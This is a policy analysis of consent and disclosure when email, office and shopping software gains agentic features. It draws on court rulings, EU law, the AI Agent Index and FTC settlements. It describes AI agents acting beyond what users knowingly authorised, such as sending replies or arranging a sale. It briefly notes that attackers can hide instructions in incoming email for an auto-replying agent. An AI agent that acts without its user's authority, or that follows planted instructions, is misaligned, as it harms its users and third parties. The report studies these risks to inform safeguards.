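For Microsoft, control means that users can review Copilot's edits afterwards and keep the ones they want. In April, Microsoft's list of planned improvements still included easier previews and clearer explanations of what Copilot had changed and why. For Google, control means that users can press Stop or take over the task. Google adds that its safeguards "aren't intended to replace your monitoring", so users are in control only as long as they keep watching. For Meta, control mainly means that users decide which apps Muse can reach and how much it can do in them.

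Each company can defend its own definition of "control". But a user who reads "you're in control" may well expect the software to ask before it does anything important, which is what the students who watched OpenClaw send an email wanted. Robb was in control in Meta's sense, because he had chosen what Muse could use, but he didn't know that a buyer was coming.

Microsoft calls the new Copilot a "collaborator", which causes a subtler problem. Feng and colleagues use the same word for a user who shares the planning and the work with the software. The word fits when a writer goes back and forth with Copilot over a difficult paragraph, but not when someone types one line and gets back a restructured report. A human collaborator who had rewritten the conclusion would normally mention it, and would take some of the blame if it was wrong. Microsoft writes that Copilot carries out tasks "like a human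 would", but does not promise in its announcement to share the blame.

### One name for answering and acting

In 2025 the National Advertising Division, part of the American advertising industry's self-regulation system, looked into whether the name "Copilot" confused people. It opened the case as part of its routine monitoring and closed it on 30 May (National Advertising Division, 2025). Its decisions are recommendations to advertisers, not court orders.

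Microsoft used the name Copilot for the assistants in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and also for Business Chat, a separate chatbot for work. Copilot in Word could create a document, but Business Chat could only write text, which the user then had to copy into Word. Yet Microsoft advertised Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data". The Division concluded that, because of the context and the shared name, consumers would not necessarily understand the difference. It recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose any important limits on what Business Chat could do.

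Microsoft's limited customer feedback showed no sign that people confused the two, and the Division relied on its own judgment of how a reader would understand the advertising. Microsoft disagreed with the Division's conclusions about the wording but agreed to follow the recommendations.

The Division worried that customers would expect too much of Copilot. Someone who asked Business Chat for a slide deck would get text and have to build the slides herself. Unwitting delegation is the reverse mistake, in which the user expects an answer and the software acts. Both mistakes can happen when a company uses one name for tools with different powers. Someone who learned in 2025 that "Copilot" in a chat window produces text would have had little reason to expect the Copilot of April 2026 to edit the file. Meta gave Muse a new name, which at least lets people know that they are dealing with something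 new.

The decision also addresses where a company puts its disclosures. Microsoft pointed out that its support pages listed Copilot's limits on document length, such as 3,000 words for rewriting. The Division replied that Microsoft had not linked those pages to the advertising claims, so they did not count as clear disclosure. Microsoft also argued that business customers could ask questions during the sales process, which typically lasted about nine months. The Division answered that later explanations cannot correct a misleading claim that drew the customer in. It repeated its long-standing view that a literally true statement can mislead in context, which is roughly what happened with the Gemini email.

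It did excuse Microsoft for leaving the length limits out of its claims. Few customers had complained about them, and Microsoft's diagnostic records showed that very few requests failed or returned truncated results because of a file's size. That was good evidence about a file-size limit, since a failed request annoys the user and leaves a trace, but it would be poor evidence about an agentic feature, because a reply that Ruth's program sent without her knowledge would appear in the records as a success.

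### What the makers of 30 agents publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic check on what companies disclose about their agents. It covers 30 prominent agents that people can use without programming skills: 12 that work through chat, five that operate a browser or device, and 13 for business workflows. For each agent, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information in public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the developers, up to the end of 2025. They did not test how the agents behave.

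They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries on safety and testing (56%). Within the safety and testing entries, the share was 44% for chat agents, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business agents.

| What developers publish | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Whether it identifies itself as an AI by default | 9 |
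| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| Stable technical details by which websites can recognise it | 7 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent, rather than only on the model behind it | 4 |
| Testing by outsiders | 3 |

Companies are more forthcoming about how to stop an agent than about most of the other items. But ten of the 30 agents had no clearly documented way to stop them, and four of those ten run without supervision. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun.

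Whether an agent identifies itself as an AI matters mostly to third parties. Six agents identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers, so a shop could not easily tell that software was placing the order. Only ChatGPT's agent attached a digital signature that a website could check. Providers of business agents generally rely on their customers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

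Staufer and colleagues assessed autonomy using Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles and found that a single product could cover much of the scale. ChatGPT's agent answers questions and acts on websites through the same chat box, so the two functions share an interface as well as a name. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

A company may have a safeguard without describing it publicly, so a gap in the index doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but fewer than a quarter responded, and only four sent substantive comments. The figures are also nearly a year old and predate Muse, which launched in September 2026.

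Even a complete entry may not help an ordinary user. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, but Ruth can't learn from a technical safety report whether her program is about to write to the plumber. The index measures what a determined researcher can find, so most users probably know much less.

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found that developers gave ample information about what their agents could do and little about safety. The second edition covers fewer agents in more depth and selects them differently, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure has improved.

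### The case for short notices

Companies have good reason not to show users everything, because people don't read long notices. Felt and colleagues found that Android users paid limited attention even to a list of an app's permissions. Meta's executives made a similar point to Axios about asking people to approve every small action.

Google's help page takes about eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace. If Google made everyone scroll through it before their first task, most would presumably scroll to the bottom and click without reading. Google could then say it had told them, but they would know no more than before.

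This is a strong argument against long notices, but it doesn't justify leaving out the facts that matter most. All six fit into a short one. Ruth's email program could show her this before it sent its first reply:

"From today this program answers routine emails for you without asking first. It can read your whole mailbox and write to anyone from your address. It is on now, and you can turn it off here. You can't take back a reply once it has been sent, and you may have to honour what the program agrees to."

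That is 55 words and takes about 15 seconds to read. It leaves out a lot, and "routine" is vague, so it should link to the help page. An example would help more, such as the reply the program would have sent to yesterday's message from the plumber.

Users would also start to ignore a notice like this if every app showed one every month. Providers should not use it for changes such as a redesigned toolbar, but only when a product first becomes able to act or when its authority grows, as with the Gemini change of July 2025 and the new Copilot default.

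People might ignore even a 55-word notice. The email experiment outlined earlier could test this by adding a group that sees the short notice. People in that group might also be more likely to switch the feature off, and that possibility gives providers a commercial reason to prefer their usual announcements.

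## Does accepting an update or a default count as consent?

Suppose Ruth reads the 55-word notice and clicks "OK". Her provider might take that click to mean that she has agreed to new contract terms, that it may change a product she already has, and that it may read her mail to answer it. The law has a different test for each, and a provider can pass one and fail another. If the feature arrives switched on and Ruth clicks nothing, the provider may still be entitled to make the change, because European law doesn't always require the customer to agree to a product change.

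### Has the user agreed to new terms?

American courts have decided many cases about whether a customer accepted a company's online terms. The issue usually comes up when the company tries to enforce an arbitration clause in those terms, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Several of the leading decisions come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

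In the Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), two women visited websites that offered free samples and gift cards. Above a large green "continue" button, a line in tiny grey letters read "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions". The judges held that neither woman had agreed to the terms. Unless a company can prove that a customer actually knew of the terms, it must show that the page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and that the customer did something that unambiguously expressed agreement.

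The grey line was barely legible, so it didn't give users adequate notice of the terms. Pressing "continue" didn't count as agreement either, because nothing on the page indicated that pressing it meant accepting them. The judges suggested wording that would have fixed this second problem: "By clicking the Continue >> button, you agree to the Terms & Conditions." By the same reasoning, someone who clicks "Restart now" under a software update has agreed only to a restart.

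Courts usually enforce terms when the user must tick a box marked "I agree", and usually refuse when the company argues that merely browsing the site was acceptance. Many sign-up pages fall in between, including those in the Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc.* (2025). Katherine Chabolla bought a trial gym subscription in January 2020 and sued after ClassPass resumed charging her when gyms reopened during the pandemic. When she signed up, she went through three screens that mentioned the terms. On one, the notice was below a Facebook option that she had no reason to read. Another had a notice that she agreed "by signing up", but its only button read "Continue". The last had "I agree" above a button marked "Redeem now", near a question about gift cards.

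Two of the three judges examined each screen separately and found that Chabolla had not agreed to the terms on any of them, because "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Judge Bybee dissented because he thought it was enough that she had typed in her card number and clicked three times beside a link to the terms. He also objected that companies would have to redesign pages of a kind the court had approved before. The result depends on small details. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (Goldman, 2026) describes a later case in which a different ClassPass sign-up screen did bind a customer.

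An agentic feature often reaches people years after they signed up, so cases about changed terms are closer to Ruth's position. In October 2023 Tile, which makes tracking devices, emailed its customers that using its apps after a certain date would mean accepting its updated terms. One customer later found the email in her spam folder, and another said she never saw it. Both kept using the app. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the new terms bound them both, though it acknowledged that a pop-up in the app would have been better notice. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, criticises the judges for assuming that people who give an email address expect to receive new contract terms there.

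Five months later the same court reached the opposite result for Scott Rickes, a former manager at Thermo Fisher. The company had emailed him four times about an arbitration agreement that would apply to anyone who didn't opt out within 45 days. It could prove that it had sent the emails but not that he had opened them. The judges held that "silence alone does not constitute assent", and that continuing to work there didn't change this. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *When Arbitration Emails Go Unread*, advise retailers to ask for a tick or a click and keep a record of it, although they note that courts are often stricter about employees than about consumers.

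Neither decision is binding precedent, and the two are hard to reconcile. The best distinction is that Tile's customers used the app, which the email had described as acceptance. Simply having an account isn't enough, at least according to the court in a case about the photo site Photobucket (Goldman, 2026, *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*).

If Ruth's provider emailed her new terms, a court that followed the Tile decision could hold that she accepted them the next time she opened her mail. But opening her mail would be a poor measure of what she wanted. She opens it because her bank and her doctor write to her there, and she would have to give up ten years of correspondence to refuse the terms.

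These cases also leave other questions open. If the terms bind Ruth, she may have to take a complaint about the feature to arbitration, but being bound by them doesn't show that she meant the program to accept a £900 boiler part. Whether she owes the plumber the money is a separate question about who answers for contracts that software makes. If the terms don't bind her, she can sue, but she still has to show that the company did something wrong.

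### May the provider change the product?

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) governs changes to software or online services that a company supplies to consumers over a period of time, whether they pay with money or, in many cases, with personal data. If the company meets certain conditions, it may go beyond the changes needed to keep the product working as promised, and it does not have to ask for fresh agreement. For example, Ruth, who lives in Dublin, might find that her email program has begun to answer routine messages.

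Ruth's contract has to allow the change and give a valid reason for it. The European Union (2019) lists some valid reasons in the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles: adapting to a new technical environment, coping with more users, and "other important operational reasons". Her provider would probably rely on a clause about improving the service. The recitals acknowledge that changes often improve a product, but none of the examples resembles a commercial decision to have an email program write to people on its own, so a court could rule for either side.

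The change must also come at no additional cost to her. A free feature meets this condition, but the company couldn't use Article 19 to switch the feature on and raise her subscription price to pay for it.

The user has to receive clear and comprehensible information about the change. An announcement of "smarter email" would be hard to defend, since she couldn't tell from it that the program now sends messages. Google's June 2025 email about Gemini might also have failed this requirement, because many readers misunderstood what was changing.

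If the change harms her access to the product or her use of it in more than a minor way, the company must tell her reasonably in advance what will change and when, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving that information or of the change, whichever is later.

Most of the argument would be about whether the new feature harms Ruth's use at all. The provider would say it has taken nothing away, since she can still read and write mail as before. She could reply that people choose an email program expecting that nothing goes out until they send it, and that she now has to check her sent folder every evening. The test is objective and depends on the product's purpose and what is normal for products of its type. Ruth has the better argument today, but it will weaken if most email programs start answering mail by themselves.

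The user has no right to leave if the company lets her keep the program without the change, at no extra cost and in proper working order. An off switch for automatic replies would probably meet this condition. A checkbox like Microsoft's, which turns off everything Copilot does in a program, probably wouldn't, because a user who liked Copilot's advice on his writing would have to give it up to turn off the editing. Companies therefore have a legal reason to offer a separate switch for agentic features, but not to keep those features off by default.

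Leaving also does little about what has already happened, since Ruth can't recall a reply by cancelling her subscription. She may have a claim for damages, but compensation is mostly governed by national law. EU law does at least prevent companies from using the contract to take away these rights before telling the customer about the change.

Article 19 protects only consumers, so an office worker whose firm buys the software can't rely on that protection. Separate rules on the sale of goods usually cover software that comes as part of a device, such as the assistant in a smart speaker.

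The directive's rules took effect in 2022, after Britain had left the EU. The nearest British law is the Consumer Rights Act 2015. It lets a company that has reserved the right to modify digital content add features if the product still matches its description and remains of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose. A term that lets the company change the product's characteristics without a valid reason may be unfair, and an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The Act has no direct counterpart to the 30-day right to leave. The DRCF's 2026 paper, which isn't a statement of policy, says businesses should help people fully understand "what they have consented to or delegated".

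### May it read the mail?

A program has to read Ruth's mail to answer it, and that means using personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a lawful basis to do this, and consent is one of six.

The leading case on defaults is *Verbraucherzentrale v. Planet49* (2019), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery with a box already ticked to accept cookies, small files that let it follow entrants' interests for advertising. An appeal court in Frankfurt had accepted this because people would realise they could remove the tick. The Court of Justice disagreed because consent requires active behaviour, and nobody can tell from a tick left in place whether a visitor agreed or never noticed the box. It also held that pressing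 the button to enter the lottery wasn't consent to cookies, because consent has to relate specifically to the use of data in question.

A default-on feature is much like a pre-ticked box in a settings menu, except that fewer people will have seen it. A provider can't treat users' leaving the feature on as consent to use their data. It can't treat a click on "Update now" as consent either, since people click that to get the update.

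The provider may still have another lawful basis. If a man asks his assistant to find a hotel booking in his email, the provider can argue that it has to read the email to deliver the service he contracted for. That argument is much weaker for a feature nobody asked for. The provider might then turn to legitimate interests, a basis that doesn't require agreement. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, sets out the test. The provider has to identify its purpose clearly, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

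Files on a person's own computer have extra protection. The cookie rule that Planet49 broke covers any information stored on a user's device, whether or not it is personal data. A company needs consent to access that information unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. This exception covers an assistant that searches a laptop because its owner asked for a missing invoice, but probably not one that starts going through the folders by default. In the second case, the company can't rely on legitimate interests instead of consent.

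The AEPD wrote its guidance for organisations and doesn't address home use, but its reasoning is useful there too. If a firm has an agent book travel instead of a clerk, through the same booking services, it may not be doing anything new with personal data, in which case it needs no new legal basis. If the agent uses data in additional ways, each use needs a legal basis, and the firm has to inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose. Ruth's provider already stored her mail and filtered it for spam, but reading it to decide what to promise a plumber looks like a new purpose.

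The guidance also includes a security rule that applies to the fourth version of her program. At a minimum, an agent shouldn't combine three things: handling unchecked material from outsiders, having access to sensitive information, and acting without supervision. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email automatically, and concludes that the organisation shouldn't allow it to do all three. Ruth's consent wouldn't remove the risk, because an attacker can hide instructions in a message to her whether or not she has ticked a box.

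The DRCF reports that its four members, all British regulators, likewise consider existing rules applicable to agents. It also reports that the data protection regulator's rules require traceable logs and meaningful human involvement.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to PPC Land's *Spain’s data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI*, a company needs explicit consent, contractual necessity or a specific national law to make such decisions. Confirming a plumber's appointment is unlikely to have such an effect, but rejecting a job applicant by email could.

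California has similar rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027. As ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* summarises them, a business that uses AI for significant decisions must notify people beforehand, let them opt out, and explain on request what the system did and why. Significant decisions include those about loans, housing, jobs and health care. The rejected applicant might therefore have rights against the employer under these rules, but Ruth would have none over a program that answers her own mail.

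### People who never clicked

Ruth's sister has never used the email program, but when she writes to Ruth about a medical diagnosis, the program reads the message to check whether it can reply. Even a perfect consent screen for Ruth wouldn't get her sister's consent.

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so Ruth generally needs no legal basis to let software read a letter addressed to her. The company behind the software does need one if it decides how to use the data. Without the sister's consent or a contract with her, the company can in practice rely only on legitimate interests. Regulators have accepted that asking everyone can be unworkable. In guidelines on collecting web pages to train AI, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, treats legitimate interests as the main route, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB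 web scraping guidelines for AI*. But a private letter deserves more protection than a public web page, and information about health needs a further legal justification besides legitimate interests.

Providers would answer that they have always scanned incoming mail for spam and viruses without asking the senders. That is a good answer for scanning, which the sister probably expects and benefits from, but not for using her news in a reply to somebody else, such as telling the plumber that Tuesday is impossible because Ruth is taking her sister to the hospital. ITPro describes the same problem in business software. An agent may have permission to read customer records and separate permission to write to a marketing system, but when it moves a customer's details from one to the other, it uses them in a way nobody agreed to.

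Limits on the program would protect the sister better than asking every sender for permission, which would be unreasonable. The program could skip messages about health and leave what one person wrote out of replies to anyone else unless Ruth approves.

Employees are in a different position because they depend on their employer. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and a clerk who worries about her job can't easily refuse her manager. European data protection authorities have long doubted that employees' consent is valid for this reason, so an employer that switches on an agent normally needs another legal basis for using its staff's data.

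The employer also has a real claim to decide. The firm's contracts and customer correspondence belong to it, and it can assign them to software as it could to a new colleague. Its claim is weaker over a message from the clerk's husband in her work mailbox, or an email the agent sends under her name. The agent's logs may also record in detail what she asked it to do, and the AEPD points out that people could ask for a copy of such records under their right of access. The AEPD also lists as a threat an organisation that shifts all responsibility to the user or to human supervision. An employer that chose the agent for the clerk shouldn't blame her for every message it sends.

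### Consent to a tool and consent to each act

Even someone who deliberately switched a feature on may not have agreed to everything it does. ITPro gives the example of a person who asks an agent why sales have dropped. The agent chooses an analysis, writes database queries and perhaps fetches market data from another system. The person asked the question but did not approve any of those steps. The Planet49 judges reasoned similarly when they held that entering a lottery did not count as consent to cookies.

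The usual reply is that general authority is normal. A landlord who hires a letting agent doesn't approve each viewing, because arranging viewings is part of what he pays the agent to do. Maurice Sikkink, chief technology officer of the software company Stormly, told ITPro that a consent pop-up at every step "would make agents almost pointless". At a webinar covered by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Ashley Zlatinov of Anthropic similarly compared constant prompts to cookie banners, which people have learned to dismiss.

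They are right that asking about every step is a bad way to protect people, as the evidence on prompt fatigue also suggests. But general authority has to come from the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The landlord gave it by choosing his letting agent, but when a feature is on by default, the company that made it has made the choice. The reply therefore doesn't work for Ruth, who was asleep, though it does for Matt Robb, who set up Muse himself.

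Robb's case shows another difficulty with the comparison. A letting agent's authority has limits that both sides take for granted. He can show the flat, but he wouldn't sell it, and he would surely mention that a stranger was coming round late at night. Marcus Tommy, a founder of the security firm MALTO Cyber, says in ITPro's article that habit, training and the job itself restrain a person who has too much access, and that "an agent has none of that". The software therefore has to include the limits that custom sets for a human agent.

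General authority can also go out of date. Harry Varatharasan of ComplyCube, an identity-checking company, calls authority "stale" when an agent's login keeps working for hours after someone has withdrawn the permission behind it. Ruth's old permission to send mail is stale too, since it predates automatic replies.

Zlatinov's compromise, a familiar one, is to always ask users about the riskiest actions and let them adjust the rest. The AEPD proposes requiring an express action by the user before an agent sends data to third parties or transfers it in bulk, and letting users set their consent by type of data, use and recipient. For Ruth, that could mean letting the agent reply about appointment times to tradesmen she has used before, and requiring it to ask her before doing anything else.

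An agent should also ask the user before agreeing to other companies' terms. An agent that books or buys will come across "I agree" buttons, and the DRCF warns that it may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, too fast for a user to follow. The AEPD would not let agents give such consents automatically without some kind of control. Otherwise, one click on "OK" could lead to dozens of agreements that Ruth has never seen, and a court would normally treat each press of an "I agree" button as good evidence that the customer had agreed.

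## How have consumer authorities and courts treated similar changes to products?

Pressing "I agree" can bind a customer to a contract, but a consumer authority can still object to what the company told her beforehand. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices whether or not the customer accepted the terms. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

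Authorities have used rules like these against companies that hid a function, added one later or charged people who hadn't knowingly agreed. Most of the cases ended in settlements, which bind only the company that signed and leave open whether it broke the law. Settlements are better evidence of what an authority will object to than of what a court would decide.

### The 75th line of a licence agreement

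Between April 2007 and January 2008, the American retailer Sears invited 15% of visitors to its websites to join an online "community". Members who installed research software and kept it for a month received $10. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2009), Sears told them by email that the software would "confidentially track your online browsing".

The software ran all the time, with no icon to show that it was running, and recorded nearly everything people did online, including on other companies' secure pages. It sent Sears the text of bank statements, prescription records and library borrowing histories. It could also record the sender, recipient and subject of emails people read on the web.

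Sears had described all this in a licence agreement, starting at about line 75, in a box that displayed ten lines at a time. Members then ticked a statement that they had read and accepted the agreement, and that everyone else who used the computer had accepted it too. The tick box started empty, so Sears had an active click from each member, which Planet49 did not have from the people who entered its lottery.

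The FTC charged Sears with deception anyway. The phrase "online browsing" had led people to think the software tracked much less than it did, and the FTC did not accept that the licence agreement corrected this. Sears settled without admitting to breaking the law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2009) gave the company three days to stop collecting data from the software and five days to destroy what it had collected. Sears also had to help people uninstall the program. Before anyone installed a future tracking program, Sears would have to show them a separate screen, ahead of any licence agreement, listing the data the program would collect. It would also have to get consent through a clearly labelled button that was not preselected.

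Alan Raul, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, objected that this cast doubt on ordinary "I accept" agreements, which courts routinely enforce. The FTC (2009) replied that it was not setting a standard for all online transactions. But it maintained that a disclosure in a licence agreement may not be enough to correct a misleading impression the company created elsewhere, and said it would judge such cases one at a time.

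A provider that advertises "smarter email" and explains deep in its terms that the program answers messages would be in much the same position as Sears. The comparison is weaker if the provider never mentions the feature, because the FTC based its case on the contrast between what Sears told people and what the software did.

Sears later persuaded the FTC to relax the order. By 2017, the original terms required the same prominent consent screen for a shopping app that remembered what was in a customer's basket as for a program that read her bank statements. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Modifying Order* exempted software that records only its own settings, whether it is working, and how people use it. The agency reasoned that a special consent screen for something customers already expect doesn't help them, and may make them think the app is doing something strange. It kept the requirement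 for broad and unexpected tracking.

Three consumer groups wanted a narrower exemption, limited to data the software needs for a function the customer has requested. The FTC refused, partly because Sears could not then offer some "anticipatory services", meaning help given before anyone asks for it. A provider could make the same argument for an email program that answers the plumber unprompted. But the FTC was discussing what an app may record about its own use, which is very different from letting the app write to other people. If the test is what users expect, the fourth version of Ruth's program needs a special screen, although a spam filter today does not need one.

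### Televisions that changed after people bought them

In February 2014 the television maker Vizio began remotely installing software on sets already in people's homes. It also built the software into new sets and turned it on by default. The software captured a selection of the pixels on the screen, second by second, and Vizio matched them against a database of programmes and adverts to identify what each household was watching. Vizio supplied the results to other companies, which could check, for example, whether a household had visited a website after seeing an advert for it.

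The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable and Monetary Relief* (2017), which New Jersey joined, describes how little TV owners were told. On the older sets, a message announced that "Smart Interactivity has been enabled on your TV" and directed owners to the settings menu and a web address. It didn't mention viewing data, and it disappeared after a minute, so anyone away from the screen could miss it. People who bought new sets from August 2014 saw no message on the screen.

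Users who opened the settings menu would have read that Smart Interactivity "Enables program offers and suggestions", but most sets had received no such offers for more than two years. In March 2016, while the authorities were investigating, Vizio sent a message that mentioned viewing data for the first time, but it disappeared after 30 seconds.

Two of the FTC's three charges concerned deception about the feature's name and purpose. The other, that the tracking itself was unfair, is more useful for agentic features because it doesn't require a misleading statement. The FTC argued that people had no reason to expect a television to track their viewing, so they couldn't reasonably avoid it. Morning Consult's *Vizio Settles With FTC in Precedent-Setting Smart TV Privacy Lawsuit* (2017) reports that the agency also treated a person's viewing as sensitive information for the first time.

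Vizio settled without admitting or denying the charges. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2017), it must tell owners prominently, and separately from any privacy policy, what it collects and shares, and get their express consent first. It must ask again if any of this changes materially. If the notice comes with a software update, Vizio must make it unavoidable. It also had to delete most of the viewing data it had collected before March 2016 and hire independent assessors to check its privacy practices for 20 years.

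The FTC announced that Vizio would pay $2.2 million, which is 20 cents for each of the 11 million connected televisions it had sold since 2010. Vizio owed $1.5 million to the FTC and $1 million to New Jersey, but the parties suspended $300,000 of the New Jersey payment. Owners received none of the money. Many of them complained under a blog post about the case, and an FTC employee explained that individual refunds would have been too small to justify printing and posting the cheques.

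Vizio's conduct is the closest match in these cases to adding an agentic feature that is on by default. The company remotely changed a product people already owned and gave the new function a name that didn't describe what it did. A similar order for Ruth's provider would require it to show her a notice she couldn't miss, get her consent before the program's first reply, and ask her again whenever the program's authority grew.

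But Vizio's tracking had almost no benefit for the people it tracked. An email program that answers routine messages saves its users time, and the FTC would have to show that the harm outweighed that benefit. The Vizio order wouldn't apply, since it covers only Vizio and its viewing data.

### The travel agent and Windows 10

In 2015 Microsoft offered Windows 10 free to people with older versions and pressed them hard to take it. Teri Goldstein, who ran a travel business in Sausalito, California, said her office computer started installing it without her permission. The installation failed, and afterwards the computer was slow, crashed, and was sometimes unusable for days.

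Goldstein sued Microsoft in small-claims court for lost income and the cost of a new computer, and won $10,000. Microsoft denied wrongdoing but dropped its appeal in 2016, saying it wanted to avoid the expense of more litigation.

Small-claims awards don't bind other courts, and it is largely unclear from this one which legal rule Microsoft broke. But Goldstein did recover money for the harm that a free, unrequested upgrade had done to her work, and her complaint had nothing to do with privacy. A small shop owner whose AI assistant cancelled a week of orders might also recover money if she could prove what the orders were worth.

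Goldstein could also point to a broken computer. An agentic feature usually leaves the computer working, so the owner has to show that a message the feature sent or a booking it made cost her money.

### New terms for old promises

Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised on its website not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting marketers this information, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children. It then rewrote its privacy policy to allow the rentals.

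In 2004, the FTC brought a case alleging that Gateway had acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information people had given under the old one, and deceptively by not telling them of the change. Gateway settled, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreeing to get customers' opt-in consent before applying any such change to information it already held.

The sum is tiny, but the FTC has kept to the principle that companies need express consent for material retroactive changes to their privacy promises, repeating it in a footnote to the modified Sears order. In February 2024, FTC staff applied the principle to AI, warning that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its terms so that it could share people's data or use it to train AI. The staff warning isn't a ruling, and it addressed the use of data rather than new product features.

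If Ruth's provider had promised to use her mail only for delivery and spam filtering, reading ten years of it to compose replies would be close to what Gateway did. But few companies have promised that their software would not act, because they had no reason to when it couldn't.

A setting can also amount to a promise. Until July 2025, turning off Gemini Apps Activity kept Gemini out of a user's messages. Under the reasoning in Gateway, Google should arguably have asked people who had turned it off for permission before changing what the setting did. Google could answer that it was not using their data in a new way for its own benefit, and that Gemini would still wait for an instruction. No authority seems to have tested either argument.

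### Fifteen minutes after the password

The FTC alleged that when a parent entered a password on an Apple device to approve one purchase, such as extra coins in a free game, a child could go on buying for 15 minutes without needing the password. It also alleged that Apple didn't tell parents about this period.

The FTC brought similar cases against Google and Amazon. Both companies at first let children run up charges without a password. They later introduced a password prompt, but entering the password opened a similar period in which further charges didn't require it.

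| Company | Further charges allowed after one password entry | Refunds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | For 15 minutes | At least $32.5 million | Settlement, January 2014 |
| Google | For 30 minutes | At least $19 million | Settlement, September 2014 |
| Amazon | Often for 15 minutes to an hour | More than $70 million in eligible charges | Court ruling, April 2016 |

The FTC argued that it is unfair to bill people without their express informed consent, meaning that they clearly agree after being told the material facts. The father had agreed to one purchase, but the companies treated his password as standing permission for 15 minutes. The "always allow" button that Matt Robb pressed in Muse gave a similar permission without the 15-minute limit.

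The settlement let Apple get consent to future charges in advance, without asking for a password every time, if it told the account holder how long the consent would last, which devices and apps it covered, which account would pay, and how to withdraw it. This is a good model for a standing permission in an agentic feature. A screen built on it would have shown Robb that Muse could accept offers and give out his address on Marketplace until he switched it off, and where to do that.

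One FTC commissioner, Joshua Wright, voted against the Apple settlement. He argued that the 15-minute period was convenient for nearly everyone, that only a very small share of customers had suffered unwanted charges, and that the FTC had not properly weighed the convenience against the harm. Providers make much the same argument against requiring agents to prompt users frequently. The argument is fair for prompts, but Apple could have kept the convenience and still told people about the period by adding a sentence or two to the screen.

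Amazon refused to settle, and Judge John Coughenour held that its billing had been unfair because parents who had downloaded a free app had little reason to expect charges. Amazon pointed out that it gave refunds, but the judge counted the time people spent getting them as a further injury. He declined to order Amazon to change its practices because it had already done so.

An agent with a saved card number can press "buy", just as the child with the tablet could, so someone has to make sure the account holder agreed. But Apple kept 30% of what the children spent, so it profited from the unwanted charges. An agent's provider may earn nothing when the agent buys the wrong shoes from an independent shop, which would make it harder for an authority to demand the money back from the provider.

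In a later case, filed in 2023, the FTC accused Amazon of signing people up for Prime without their consent through dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. One was a prominent button that enrolled customers at checkout, next to a much less noticeable way to decline. The FTC relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that sell subscriptions online to explain the terms before taking payment details, get express informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

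In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million people had been enrolled in Prime without wanting to be or had struggled to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, but it had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and a way to cancel that was as easy as signing up.

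Four months later, Amazon began moving some Prime members to Alexa+ without letting them decline beforehand. The Act protects people from charges they didn't agree to. Alexa+ came free with their membership, so members who didn't want it have no unwanted charge to complain about, even though the two events look alike.

### The plan Microsoft did not mention

Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family subscriptions in Australia in October 2024 and elsewhere in January 2025. Customers who wanted to keep Word and Excel without Copilot, at the old price, could move to a "Classic" plan. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleges that Microsoft hid this option from about 2.7 million people.

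| Annual plan | Classic, without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, Australia | A$109 | A$159 |
| Family, Australia | A$139 | A$179 |
| Personal, Britain | £59.99 | £84.99 |

The ACCC gives the example of a subscriber whose Personal plan was due to renew on 19 April 2025. On 9 January Microsoft emailed to tell her it was adding AI features and raising the price. On 13 April it emailed again to say it would charge her A$159 unless she cancelled. Neither email mentioned the Classic plan. She would have found it only by choosing "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page, which few people who need Word for work would do out of curiosity.

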